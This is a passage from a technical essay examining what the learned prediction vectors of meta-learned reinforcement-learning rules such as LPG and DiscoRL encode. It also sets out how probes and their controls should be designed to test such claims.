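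But that one number could be something other than the expected discounted return, such as a nonlinear function of future rewards or a combination of rewards with termination and action probabilities. The vector y can also contain information that is missing from φ's output, because the LSTM can use the rewards within the fragment differently for each entry. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a steady reward, the first 20 steps contribute about 88% of the return, so an entry could approximate a short-horizon value at the start of a fragment with little bootstrapping. This affects how to interpret the tests in which Oh and colleagues recovered values at several discount factors from y.

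The reviewer's objection is therefore strongest for the information passed from one fragment to the next, and weaker for the vector as a whole, where the inputs and the outer objective allow more than one encoding.

### Later versions of LPG

In 2023, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues kept LPG's architecture but changed how training environments were chosen. Their method, GROOVE, generates random grid worlds and tends to reuse those where an agent trained with A2C most outperforms one trained with the learned rule. After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had a higher average score than LPG on 39 Atari games, a lower one on 17, and the same on one.

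The training environments affect how useful the rule is. Oh et al. reported that adding delayed chains to the training environments improved results on Atari, but Jackson et al. point out that this earlier work compared only three sets of environments, which differed in both the number and kind of environments they contained. In a more controlled comparison on simplified Atari games, LPG did better after training on five hand-designed grid worlds than on 64 random ones.

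The environments plausibly also affect what y encodes. GROOVE selects levels that A2C can solve, which might even favour predictions that resemble A2C's value function. The GROOVE paper doesn't test this. It calls y a "bootstrap vector" and leaves its meaning to the learned rule, and its experiments measure agents' returns.

Goldie and colleagues later retrained LPG with settings from the GROOVE work, including a target width of 8 rather than 30. They also trained new networks to imitate the resulting rule. A same-sized copy and a smaller one both achieved higher average returns on the simplified Atari games, though with more uncertainty. These copies reproduce the rule's outputs but don't show what the predictions mean. For other learned algorithms, they asked a language model to propose improved code, starting from a hand-written algorithm. They left LPG out because its categorical vector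 made it impractical to find a suitable starting algorithm in the literature.

Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave the rule two more inputs: the fraction of the agent's training completed and the logarithm of the training's total length. They also replaced meta-gradients with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the rule, run agents for their whole lifetimes, and move the rule towards the changes that give higher final returns. The new rule adapted to the length of training and outperformed LPG at every length tested. When they trained it with meta-gradients over short windows instead, its returns were lower and it showed no sign of adapting.

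The time inputs complicate the idea that a prediction's meaning is its fixed point. The rule can give the same experience different targets early and late in training, so the fixed point may move even if the policy stays the same. The researchers analysed the policy's entropy, the size of the updates and the return, but didn't examine the contents of y.

"Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" suggests that the prediction vector y could encode something other than value, such as state visitation. LPG would have difficulty making y predict the expected number of future visits to each state, because its inputs don't identify the states. It could more easily make y record past visits. Suppose that a table-based agent's y starts at the same point in every state, that the rule always gives the same target, and that each visit closes half the remaining gap. After three visits to a state,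 the prediction there will be an eighth of the original distance from the target. The rule could use that distance to treat new and familiar states differently. Once the predictions converged, though, y would be the same in every state, so tests that examine only converged predictions would miss this record.

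## What a probe can show about a prediction vector

LPG's inputs and outer objective allow several encodings, so finding out which one an agent's predictions use requires measurement, usually with a probe. Probes are easy to train, but a high score can have several causes other than the predictions using the encoding being tested.

### How a probe works

The probe's input is the prediction vector y(s) at each of many states. The researcher chooses a quantity q(s) that the vector might contain, such as ordinary value, and a class of functions, such as all weighted sums of the vector's entries. Without changing the agent, the researcher finds the function f in that class that best predicts q(s) from y(s) on one set of states, then scores f on held-out states.

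When the quantity is a number, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(q − f(y))² / Σ(q − mean of q)²

Suppose four held-out states have values of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 1.5. Guessing the mean, 3, for every state would give 14, so R² is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. Scores can fall below 0 without limit, and predictions of 6, 3, 2 and 1 would score −2.7. For this reason, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for the positions of objects, reports extreme negative scores as −1.

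When the quantity is a category, the simplest score is accuracy, which can mislead if one category is rare. If 10 of 100 states are within ten steps of the end of an episode, a probe that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses the macro F1 score instead, which scores each category separately and averages the scores, so the probe that always predicts "no" would get about 0.47.

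### From a score to a claim

Suppose a linear probe predicts value from y with an R² of 0.9. To conclude that the discovered rule has made y encode value, one also has to accept that:

- the held-out states are new to the probe
- the probe reads value off the vector instead of working it out for itself
- no simpler quantity that correlates with value explains the score
- if y scores better than some other output, this is not just because y has more entries
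- value is in y because of y's targets, not just because y shares layers with the policy.

Any of these can be false while the score stays at 0.9.

### Held-out states that are not new

Consecutive states of a game are often almost identical, and so are their values. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of the states, most of them will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorising. The remedy is to hold out whole episodes or, better, whole environments. Bush and colleagues probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels. Separate environments are particularly important when an agent stores its predictions in a table, because the same states recur in every episode with the same y.

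Slow drift can also create false matches. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) examined the evidence that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values of actions. The study simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and compared them with action values from unrelated simulated learners. A standard test classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced about 10%, and doubling the number of trials didn't help. The test assumes that trials are independent, but both signals change slowly, so neighbouring trials are correlated.

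One remedy is to check whether a neuron matches the values from its own recording session better than those from other sessions. In one set of real recordings, this test cut the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* responds to the critique behind this test, but agrees that slow fluctuations in both neural activity and action values make a genuine correlation between them hard to demonstrate.

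Agents drift during training too. Their policies usually become less random while their predictions move away from their initial values. A probe trained on data pooled from all of training could therefore predict policy entropy from y just by detecting how far training has progressed. Training a separate probe at each checkpoint avoids this. Researchers can also use episodes in place of recording sessions and compare y with quantities from other episodes. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* points out that this kind of test does not require individual trials to be independent.

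### Probes that work out the answer themselves

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself rather than the representations. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal representations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

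| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly identical accuracy on the real labels. The large network could have done almost as well on meaningless labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting it to 10 hidden units fixed much of this problem and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting, did not reliably help.

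Even a linear probe can memorise the labels in a small environment. A linear probe on LPG's y has 30 adjustable weights, so it can usually fit any labels, including random ones, if there are 30 or fewer distinct states. For numerical quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the control by shuffling the true values among the examples. It reports how much lower the real probe's error is than the control's, as a percentage of the control's error. For example, a probe error of 0.2 and a control error of 0.5 would be a reduction of 60%.

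Control tasks assume that a representation cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, describing a probe that reached 74% on random labels even though other tests suggested it was highly selective. The objection is serious for table-based agents. If y happens to be different in every state, it identifies the state, and a probe can look up a random label from it without being especially powerful.

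Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. In one version, the probe trains on a small part of the data and predicts the next part, then trains on both and predicts the part after that. The score is the total number of bits needed to correct its predictions, so a probe that needs a lot of data to succeed scores badly. For ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random labels needed more bits, as they should, at about 302,000 compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

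All of this suggests that "how much information does y contain?" is an incomplete question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a model class V:

I(y → q) = H(q) − H(q|y)

H(q|y) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach when given y, and H(q) is the lowest without y. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original in the classical sense, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. When V contains only linear models with errors of a fixed size, the difference H(q) − H(q|y) is R² multiplied by the variance of q.

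The quarter-turn rule shows how much the class of probe can matter. When there is only one reward, the length of the rule's vector equals the ordinary value. In a five-state chain with a single reward at the end, a probe that can compute lengths scores 1, while the best linear probe scores only 0.24, even on the states used to fit it. Both scores are correct, because each measures how well that class of probe can recover the value from the vector.

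### Simpler quantities that correlate with the target

In that chain, the value of a state is 0.9 raised to the number of steps before the reward. A vector that encoded only the number of steps would therefore pass a test for value. Adding rewards of different sizes would separate the two quantities.

Policy and value are harder to separate, because agents tend to choose actions that lead to high value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated learners that adjusted their choice probabilities directly, without calculating action values, and neurons that represented only those probabilities. The standard test still classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons. A probe for value on an actor-critic agent's y could likewise succeed even if y encoded only the policy.

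Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs already allow, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the system receives. The useful number is the fraction of the gap that the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a model of gene activity in single cells, raw R² values of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another covered similar shares of the gap, 57% and 52%, because the floors were 0.60 and 0.13.

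Garg also rechecked published probes of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Predicting the board from which player placed each disc, ignoring all later flips, is 80% accurate. A published linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached 74%, so it was no evidence that the network tracked flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99%, compared with a baseline of 81%. The network represented the flips relative to the player whose turn it was.

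Probe accuracy on an untrained network is another useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper shows that a probe can detect the sentiment of film reviews at better than chance from a language model with random weights. A probe can find information in any network that preserves its input.

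### Wide vectors and shared layers

Oh and colleagues compared value predictions from LPG's 30 entries with predictions from a single number. The 30 entries could give better predictions without containing more information, because a wider vector can make the same information easier for a probe to use. Suppose the value of a state is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the probe has to predict whether it is nonzero. A linear probe on the value itself has an R² of 0, because the best-fitting line is flat. If three entries mark the three possible values instead, a linear probe has an R² of 1, although the entries contain no extra information about the state.

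Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, keep the input sizes equal. For a baseline B, such as the value output, they train one probe on B together with the vector and another on B together with zeros:

gain = score(B, y) − score(B, 0)

Conditional probing has another advantage over scoring B and y separately, since y gets credit for what it adds to B even if it omits most of what B contains. In ELMo's second layer, for instance, separate scoring gave 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the input layer, and conditional probing gave 0.20.

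But zeros match only the size of the input, since they give the probe nothing to use. In the three-value example, the conditional gain would still be 1. A fairer baseline replaces the zeros with fixed random nonlinear functions of B, one for each entry of y. If those raise the score as much as y does, the advantage came from re-expressing information already in B.

A baseline can also benefit from having more inputs. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines Disco103, the rule that DiscoRL found on 103 environments. Agents trained with Disco103 output predictions with no assigned meaning, as well as a conventional value prediction made up of 601 probabilities over a grid. A test of what the prediction vector y adds should include all 601 probabilities in the baseline, because the single value computed from them discards any other information they contain.

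Shared layers are a problem even when the widths match. The features that y shares with the policy may contain value because the policy needs it, and almost any final layer would then pass some of it on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising individual blocks of a network as a control. A researcher could keep the trained shared layers, give the prediction layer new random weights, and probe its output. If the score were similar, the probe would provide no evidence that y's targets put value there. The targets could still have contributed, because training y may have shaped the shared layers. Table-based agents avoid this ambiguity because they have no shared layers.

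### What is different about prediction vectors

A prediction vector has its own targets, unlike the hidden layers that most probing research studies, so researchers can do more than decode it. They can freeze the policy, let the predictions settle, and study the fixed point directly. They can then move one reward and let the predictions settle again to see which entries change, and by how much at each distance from the reward. They can also probe the targets. If a quantity can be decoded from the prediction vector y but not from its average target, shared features are a likely explanation.

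The meaning of each entry in y can differ between discovery runs, so the weights of a probe trained for one discovered rule can't be used to interpret another rule's predictions. Each rule needs its own probe, and only the probes' scores can be compared across rules. Agents trained with the same rule may be able to share a probe, because the rule sets a target for each numbered entry. If entry 7 has a stable meaning under that rule, a probe trained on one agent should work on another agent in an unfamiliar environment.

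This kind of transfer is strong evidence because simple shortcuts often fail to transfer. Garg found an example in published probes that detect whether a language model is processing a true statement. A classifier that used only the wording of statements comparing the sizes of numbers scored at least 97% on those statements but 49% on Spanish–English translations. Probes of the model's internal state scored 97% on the translations.

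Finally, the contents of y may change as the policy improves, so a result at one checkpoint may not hold at the next. In Disco103, the targets can change even when the policy is frozen, because the rule carries a memory from one update to the next. Luo found that resetting this memory to zero after every update narrowed the range of reward sizes on which agents could master Catch from six powers of ten to three. An experimenter therefore needs to record the rule's memory along with the agent's parameters.

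### A protocol for future policy entropy

LPG's inputs make it possible to forecast, for example, how random the policy will be later. The following test checks whether y contains information about this that is not in the policy and value outputs.

1. **Choose the agents.** Take several agents trained with one discovered rule, at checkpoints where their policies still vary between states. If a policy has become nearly deterministic everywhere, there is almost no entropy left to predict and a low score means little.
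2. **Define the quantity.** Use the average entropy of the policy over the next ten steps. Leave out the current step, because the policy output already gives its entropy exactly. Leave out states with fewer than ten steps remaining, or a vector that only signals the end of an episode could pass. Average over many runs from each state to reduce noise.
3. **Build the baseline.** Include all the action probabilities, the current entropy, the complete value output and the step number. LPG's agents have no value output, so train an ordinary critic on the frozen policy.
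4. **Split the data by environment.** Train, tune and test the probes on different levels. Fit both a linear probe and a network with ten hidden units, since a gain that appears only in the linear probe may be repackaging.
5. **Run the controls.** Replace y with each of the substitutes in the table below. One of them is y from another episode at the same step, which preserves any link with time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, shuffling labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning.
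6. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Resample whole environments and agents, not individual time steps. Then test the probe on agents it was not trained on, and repeat the experiment with rules from other discovery runs.

The scores in this table are invented, to show how to read a result:

| Input added to the baseline | R² | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.50 | Information already in the baseline |
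| y from another episode, same step | 0.51 | Links with time |
| Random functions of the baseline | 0.55 | Width |
| Output of a re-randomised prediction layer | 0.60 | Shared layers |
| The real y | 0.62 | |
| Full observation, with a large network | 0.80 | Ceiling |

The probe scores 0.62 with y, which is 0.12 higher than with zeros and closes 40% of the available gap of 0.30. Random functions of the baseline gain 0.05 over zeros, and an untrained prediction layer gains 0.10. Only the remaining 0.02 is evidence that training y on its targets made it forecast entropy, and that difference could easily disappear in another set of environments. If the untrained layer had scored 0.51, y's score of 0.62 would be good evidence that the rule trains y to encode this forecast, though not that the rule uses the forecast.

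## Do Learned Policy Gradient's predictions amount to value functions?

Oh and colleagues write in their abstract that LPG discovers "its own alternative to the concept of value functions", and in their introduction that the discovered functions converge towards an encoding of value. These descriptions suggest quite different things about the prediction vector y, but both can be true, since a vector could contain values without being a value function. Their evidence comes from three tests, in which they plotted y over a grid world, trained a probe to read values from it, and checked whether y settles in the same place from different starting points.

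In these tests, the agent's policy was fixed and LPG updated only the predictions, y. This is also how one would compute an ordinary value function for a given policy. It allows y to reach its fixed point, but the tests don't show what y contains while an agent is still learning.

### A map of the predictions

The first test used a near-optimal policy in a tabular grid world with two objects worth 1 and two worth −1. To guard against overfitting, Oh and colleagues chose a grid and a set of actions that were not used in meta-training. Agents in meta-training had either nine actions (eight moves and staying put) or 18, with the extra nine for collecting objects from nearby cells.

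After LPG updated y, some of y's 30 entries were large around the positive objects, and these values extended to nearby states much as the true values did. Oh and colleagues concluded that LPG trains the agent to predict future rewards and bootstraps from those predictions.

The agent stored its predictions in a table with separate entries for each state, so the spread from one state to its neighbours must have come from LPG's targets. The same picture from a neural network would be less informative, because a network tends to give similar outputs in similar states whatever its targets are.

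Still, reward information can spread to earlier states without bootstrapping. LPG processes experience in 20-step fragments, and many of the tabular training worlds are 11-by-11 grids. In an open grid of that size, with diagonal moves, no cell is more than ten moves from any other, so an agent heading for an object would often reach it within a single fragment. The LSTM, which runs backwards through the fragment, could then pass the reward to the targets for all the earlier steps without using y at the next state.

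The map is also a poor test of how y responds to negative rewards. A near-optimal policy avoids the objects worth −1, so they hardly affect the values around them. An entry that recorded only how soon the agent will collect something could look much the same as one that recorded value. Because the 30 entries add up to 1, when some rise near the rewards, others must fall there. A resemblance to value in some entries is therefore weak evidence about the whole vector.

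### Reading values at four discount factors

The second test measures the resemblance. Oh and colleagues generated y in many grid worlds with a discount factor of 0.995, then trained a one-layer perceptron, a small neural network, to predict a state's true value from its 30 predictions. They did this for true values at discount factors of 0.995, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9.

For comparison, they used TD(λ) to learn ordinary values at a discount factor of 0.995, and trained a second regression model to predict the value at each of the four discount factors from that single number. They measured both models' mean squared error on ten held-out grid worlds at successive points as the predictions converged.

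At a discount factor of 0.995, the values decoded from y were almost as accurate as those from TD(λ), even though the TD(λ) model only had to copy its input. At the lower discount factors, y still gave good estimates, whereas the single number from TD(λ) did not contain enough information to produce estimates as accurate.

This design avoids two of the usual problems with probes, because the researchers held out whole grid worlds and tabular agents have no shared layers. The entries also seem to have stable meanings under this rule, since the same probe worked in the held-out grid worlds.

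Meta-training also did not use the two lowest discount factors, 0.95 and 0.9. According to Oh and colleagues, each lifetime used a discount factor of either 0.995 or 0.99. The outer objective rewarded the rule for storing values at 0.95 or 0.9 only if those values helped agents earn more reward.

### Why a single number falls short

Suppose the agent will receive a reward of 1 after 20 steps in one state and a reward of 0.905 immediately in another. At a discount factor of 0.995, both states have a value of 0.905. A model given only this value must make the same prediction for both states at any other discount factor, even though their true values there differ. If the two states are equally common, its best prediction is halfway between the two true values, which leaves the error in the last column.

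| Discount factor | Value of 1 in 20 steps | Value of 0.905 now | Lowest possible mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.905 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.905 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.905 | 0.153 |

Training can't reduce these errors, because the input is the same for both states. A vector can differ between the states if at least one of its entries depends on when the reward arrives.

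In LPG's grid worlds every object is worth 1 or −1, so a reward of 0.905 never occurs. If each state led to exactly one reward of 1, a single number would be enough. The value at a discount factor of 0.995 would determine how far away the reward was, and raising it to the power of 21 would give the value at 0.9. But a single number isn't enough in these worlds, because they have several objects, some of which reappear. Two rewards of 1, each 158 steps away, are together worth about 0.906 at 0.995, almost the same as one reward 20 steps away, but they are worth practically nothing at 0.9.

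Small errors in TD(λ)'s scalar values can also become large ones at lower discount factors, even when the information is there in principle. With a single reward, an estimate of 0.99 for a state whose true value is 1 is off by only 0.01, but raising it to the power of 21 gives 0.81, which is off by 0.19.

### Where the short horizons could come from

LPG may fill in the short horizons from the rewards within each 20-step fragment, with little bootstrapping, so the test doesn't necessarily show that it maintains several value functions, each with its own horizon. If rewards arrive steadily, a fragment covers most of the value at a discount factor of 0.9 and 64% of it at 0.95, but only 18% at 0.99.

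At a discount factor of 0.995 this shortcut is much less useful, because most of the value can lie beyond the fragment. To give accurate values there, y has to carry information from one fragment to the next. So the comparison at 0.995, where y only came close to an ordinary critic, may be the better evidence that LPG bootstraps, while those at 0.95 and 0.9 are better evidence that y contains something a single value lacks.

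Placing rewards farther away could separate the two explanations. In a corridor where the first reward is always more than 20 steps away, no fragment that begins at the first state contains a reward. If a probe could still distinguish a reward 30 steps away from a larger one 60 steps away when both have the same value at a discount factor of 0.995, information about timing must have passed through y. The published test can't separate the explanations because it averages over grid worlds with rewards at many different distances.

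### Fairer rivals for thirty numbers

The comparison is also between 30 numbers and one. It shows that y contains more information than a single value at a discount factor of 0.995, but a hand-designed critic with 30 outputs might too.

Critics that estimate values at several discount factors existed before LPG. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained one network to output many action values, each with its own discount factor. They wanted agents that discount hyperbolically, as people and animals often seem to, so that a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt). A weighted combination of ordinary exponential discounts can approximate this curve. For example, averaging a state's values at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 gives a reward 20 steps away a weight of 0.47. No single discount factor produces the same weights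 as this average at every delay.

A hand-designed critic of this kind would handle the equal-value example. If its discount factors included the four used in the test, it would do well almost by definition, so a fairer version would leave those four out. The test would then compare how well values at horizons that nobody had chosen in advance can be estimated from each set of 30 numbers. If the critic did as well as y, the advantage over TD(λ) would be a familiar benefit of learning at several timescales, whereas a better result for y would be more surprising.

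*Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) describes another possible rival. It splits a long-horizon value into parts and uses short-term estimates to help train the longer-term ones. For a reward of 1 that arrives in 20 steps, the first part could be the value at a discount factor of 0.9, which is 0.12. Adding further parts of about 0.24, 0.46 and 0.09 would give the values at 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 in turn. The partial sums provide the shorter-horizon values as a by-product. LPG's predictions might have a similar structure, with short-horizon information used as a step towards long-horizon values.

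Another comparison would use a distributional critic. The categorical method learns a list of probabilities, as LPG does, so it could match y in width and format while using only one discount factor. In the equal-value example it would do no better than the scalar, because the return is certain to be 0.905 in both states. If the second state instead gave an immediate reward of 1 with probability 0.905 and nothing otherwise, the average return would still be 0.905, but the two distributions would differ. A probe could then learn to associate each distribution with a different value at a discount factor of 0.9. In a random environment, y could likewise reveal timing through information about the spread of returns. This explanation would become more plausible if a distributional critic matched y in the regression test.

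Instead of widening TD(λ)'s value to match y, one could probe φ(y), the single number that the LSTM receives in place of y. This probe would have as many inputs as a probe on TD(λ)'s value. It might recover the value at a discount factor of 0.995 but not at the others, in which case the extra horizons would be in y but not in φ(y).

The results of Fedus and colleagues suggest one reason why optimising for return would lead to predictions at several horizons. They found that learning values at many discount factors often improved Rainbow, a strong Atari agent, even when the agent chose its actions in the usual way. They treated the extra values as an auxiliary task, which can help by improving the features that a network's outputs share. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) explores whether biological learning also uses multiple timescales.

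The auxiliary-task explanation does not fit LPG very well, though. Nine of its 15 training environments used tabular agents, which have no shared features to improve. In those environments, extra horizons could help only if LPG used them to set better targets. Otherwise, they would be a by-product of how it builds y.

### Two starting points

The third test is whether y converges to stable values, which LPG does not guarantee. Oh and colleagues started two copies of the predictions from different random values, updated both with LPG, and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. On average across 128 grid worlds, the two copies converged to almost the same values.

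This result rules out three serious problems. If LPG left predictions wherever they started, the two copies would have stayed apart. If y cycled, two random starts would usually put the copies at different points in the cycle, and the divergence between them would not disappear. If y had two equally likely end points, the copies would reach different ones in about half of the grid worlds.

Rare exceptions could easily go unnoticed. If one start in 100 led to a different destination, the copies would disagree in about 2% of the worlds, or two or three out of 128, and the average would barely change. A table of the largest divergences would be more useful than the mean for finding these exceptions.

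Convergence also doesn't show what the predictions encode. A rule that always gave every state the same target would pass the convergence test, but its predictions would encode nothing about the environment. The test and the value regression are more convincing together, because the test suggests that y's final contents depend little on where it started, and the regression suggests that those contents include value.

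The test covers only small tabular environments under a fixed policy, whereas the agents in Atari and in six of the 15 training environments used neural networks. In a neural network, changing the prediction for one state also changes it for others, and even ordinary temporal-difference learning has no general guarantee of convergence.

The y that LPG uses during learning may often differ from the y in these tests. The published curves run for about 200 to 300 iterations. If each iteration is one ordinary update, that is about a tenth of a tabular agent's lifetime in the grid worlds, and in normal training the policy would have changed considerably by then. One could save an agent partway through training, record its predictions, then freeze the policy and keep updating the predictions until they converge. The difference between the two sets of predictions would show how much of what the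 converged predictions encode also applies to an agent that is still learning.

### Containing values and being a value function

Together, the tests make a good case that one can decode approximate values at several horizons from y, at least in small grid worlds with a fixed policy. The claim that y *is* a value function is stronger. Examining it would take an analysis like the one suggested by the reviewer of Oh and colleagues' paper who suspected rediscovery, of whether LPG's predictions differ enough from the Bellman equation.

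Many update rules lead to the same values, so accurate values at the end of training don't settle whether Learned Policy Gradient's predictions amount to value functions. With a table and a fixed policy, one-step targets, 20-step targets and TD(λ) all have the true value function as their fixed point, but they reach it through different updates. At a discount factor of 0.995, raising the estimate for the next state by 0.1 raises a one-step target by 0.0995. A 20-step target doesn't depend on that estimate, but rises by 0.0905 when the estimate for the state 20 steps ahead is raised by 0.1.

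An experimenter could make the same small changes to y and decode LPG's targets. If the decoded targets moved by these amounts, LPG would be using a recognisable form of temporal-difference learning in an unusual format. LPG would be doing something else if the movement depended on the size of the reward or on how confident the policy was, even if the decoded values were eventually correct.

The claim that y contains *only* values is also untested, because the regression predicted values from y but not the reverse. The 30 entries of y add up to 1, so 29 of them can vary freely, and four values could occupy only a small part of that space. The rest might encode the number of steps left in the episode, the policy's likely confidence, or nothing useful.

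It would help to run the regression in reverse, training a model to predict all 30 entries of y from a state's true values at many discount factors. If it predicts them almost perfectly on new grid worlds, y encodes little beyond those values. If it predicts some entries poorly, those are the ones to investigate, though the failure might only mean that they depend on the distribution of returns or on a nonlinear function of rewards.

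Varying the policy would be just as informative. Under a near-optimal policy, a state's value depends heavily on how quickly the agent can reach the positive objects, so a vector that recorded only distances to objects could be enough to estimate values fairly accurately. Under a random policy, or one that steers the agent into the objects worth −1, the same distances would correspond to very different values. Training a probe on predictions from good policies and testing it on predictions from bad ones would show whether y follows the policy's actual returns, as a value function must.

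### What later work has examined

These follow-up experiments would take fairly little compute. Jackson and colleagues released the first complete open-source implementation of LPG in 2023, and it runs meta-training in three hours on a single GPU.

The value regression appears to have no published replication or reanalysis. None of the groups that have retrained LPG, including Jackson and colleagues in 2024 and Goldie and colleagues in 2025, repeated it. Luo's more recent interventions were on Disco103, not LPG.

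A replication would be useful because the original tests appear to describe a single discovered rule, and another run of meta-training could find a different encoding that gives agents just as much reward. The retrained versions also differ from the original in ways that could affect the encoding. The eight-entry vector that Goldie and colleagues used leaves less room to encode several horizons, and the evolution strategies in the 2024 work may produce different predictions. If values at four discount factors could be decoded from all of these versions, that would suggest the outer loop tends to find such predictions because they are useful. They might be an accident of one training run if only the original had them.

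## What DiscoRL's prediction vectors appear to encode

An LPG agent can store information about distant rewards only in its prediction vector. DiscoRL agents also have a conventional value output, so their unlabelled predictions can hold other information. Oh and colleagues report that these predictions identify upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's policy will be. The public evidence that the predictions contain such information is fairly good, but the evidence that no familiar kind of prediction could account for it is much weaker.

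### The agent's five outputs

An agent needs five outputs in *disco-torch*, a community version of the released Disco103 rule, according to asystemoffields. The sizes below are for a game with three actions, such as Catch.

| Output | Size | Where its target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3 | Meta-network |
| y, a prediction for the current state | 600 | Meta-network |
| z, a prediction for each action | 3 × 600 | Meta-network |
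| Value of each action | 3 × 601 | Conventional estimate of the return |
| Next step's policy, for each action | 3 × 3 | The agent's policy one step later |

Oh and colleagues gave y and z no meaning in advance. The *disco-torch* documentation labels y a "value prediction vector" but includes no test of what y contains, so the label isn't evidence that y encodes value.

A small LSTM inside the agent produces the outputs for individual actions. In the agents that Luo audited, this LSTM has 128 units. It takes an action as input, so the agent has one z for moving left and another for moving right, even in a state where the agent always moves left.

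### What the meta-network works with

Like LPG's meta-network, DiscoRL's runs a 256-unit LSTM backwards through a piece of experience and uses networks with 16 hidden units to compress y and z to one number each. But DiscoRL's meta-network also processes information about every action and outputs a target probability for each one, while LPG's receives only the probability of the action taken and outputs a single policy signal.

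A second LSTM, with 128 units, carries memory across the agent's lifetime. It receives averages over each batch of experience, and its output scales signals inside the first network. The whole rule has about 754,000 parameters.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a reader's summary of the DiscoRL article, lists the meta-network's inputs as the agent's outputs, the rewards and the signals that mark the end of an episode. It does not list game images. The agent can use anything in an image to make a prediction, but the meta-network has to build the prediction's target from its own inputs. Those inputs include the agent's policy, so the meta-network could directly train the agent to predict future policy entropy.

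In the notes, the divergence between target and prediction also has the target first, the reverse of LPG's order. If this order is right, each entry of y converges to the ordinary average of its targets when the policy and the rule's memory stay fixed. That would make it somewhat easier to interpret than an entry of LPG's vector.

### What the value output leaves out

People, not the outer loop, chose the target for the value output. It uses a method called Retrace, which combines discounted rewards with later value estimates and corrects for experience that an older version of the policy gathered. The output assigns probabilities to 601 points between −300 and 300, on a compressed scale:

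h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

For example, a return of 1 compresses to about 0.415, so its target puts probability 0.415 on the point 1 and 0.585 on the point 0. The agent recovers the value by averaging the points, weighted by their probabilities, and then reversing the compression.

This output can carry information about distant rewards back to earlier steps, as LPG's prediction vector had to. The discovered rule also has access to that information. Luo notes that the rule keeps running averages of temporal-difference errors and of advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average. Both the errors and the advantages depend on the value estimates.

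Still, y could encode much that the value output does not. The value output has a single discount factor, 0.997 in Luo's experiments, so its estimate can be the same for a small reward soon and a larger one later. The compression also distorts the estimate when returns are random. If the return is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the average on the compressed scale is 0.62, which decodes to 1.62 rather than the true mean of 2. A certain return of 1.62 would give the same estimate. A useful y might therefore record when rewards will arrive, how uncertain they are, or something unrelated to reward.

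Nothing forces y to specialise in this way, though. The outer loop optimises the agents' returns, and a second copy of the value would take up few of y's 600 entries. Layers that y shares with the value output probably contain value information in any case. Decoding value from y would therefore be less informative for DiscoRL than it was for LPG. What y adds to the agent's other outputs matters more.

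### Large rewards, future entropy and image regions

On their project page, Oh and colleagues write that the predictions identify "important features about upcoming events on moderate time-scales", and give future policy entropies and large-reward events as examples. The page doesn't give a number of steps for "moderate" and refers readers to the article for details.

According to second-hand observations in the reader's notes, the predictions often spike before salient events such as large rewards and depend on different parts of the image than the policy and value outputs do.

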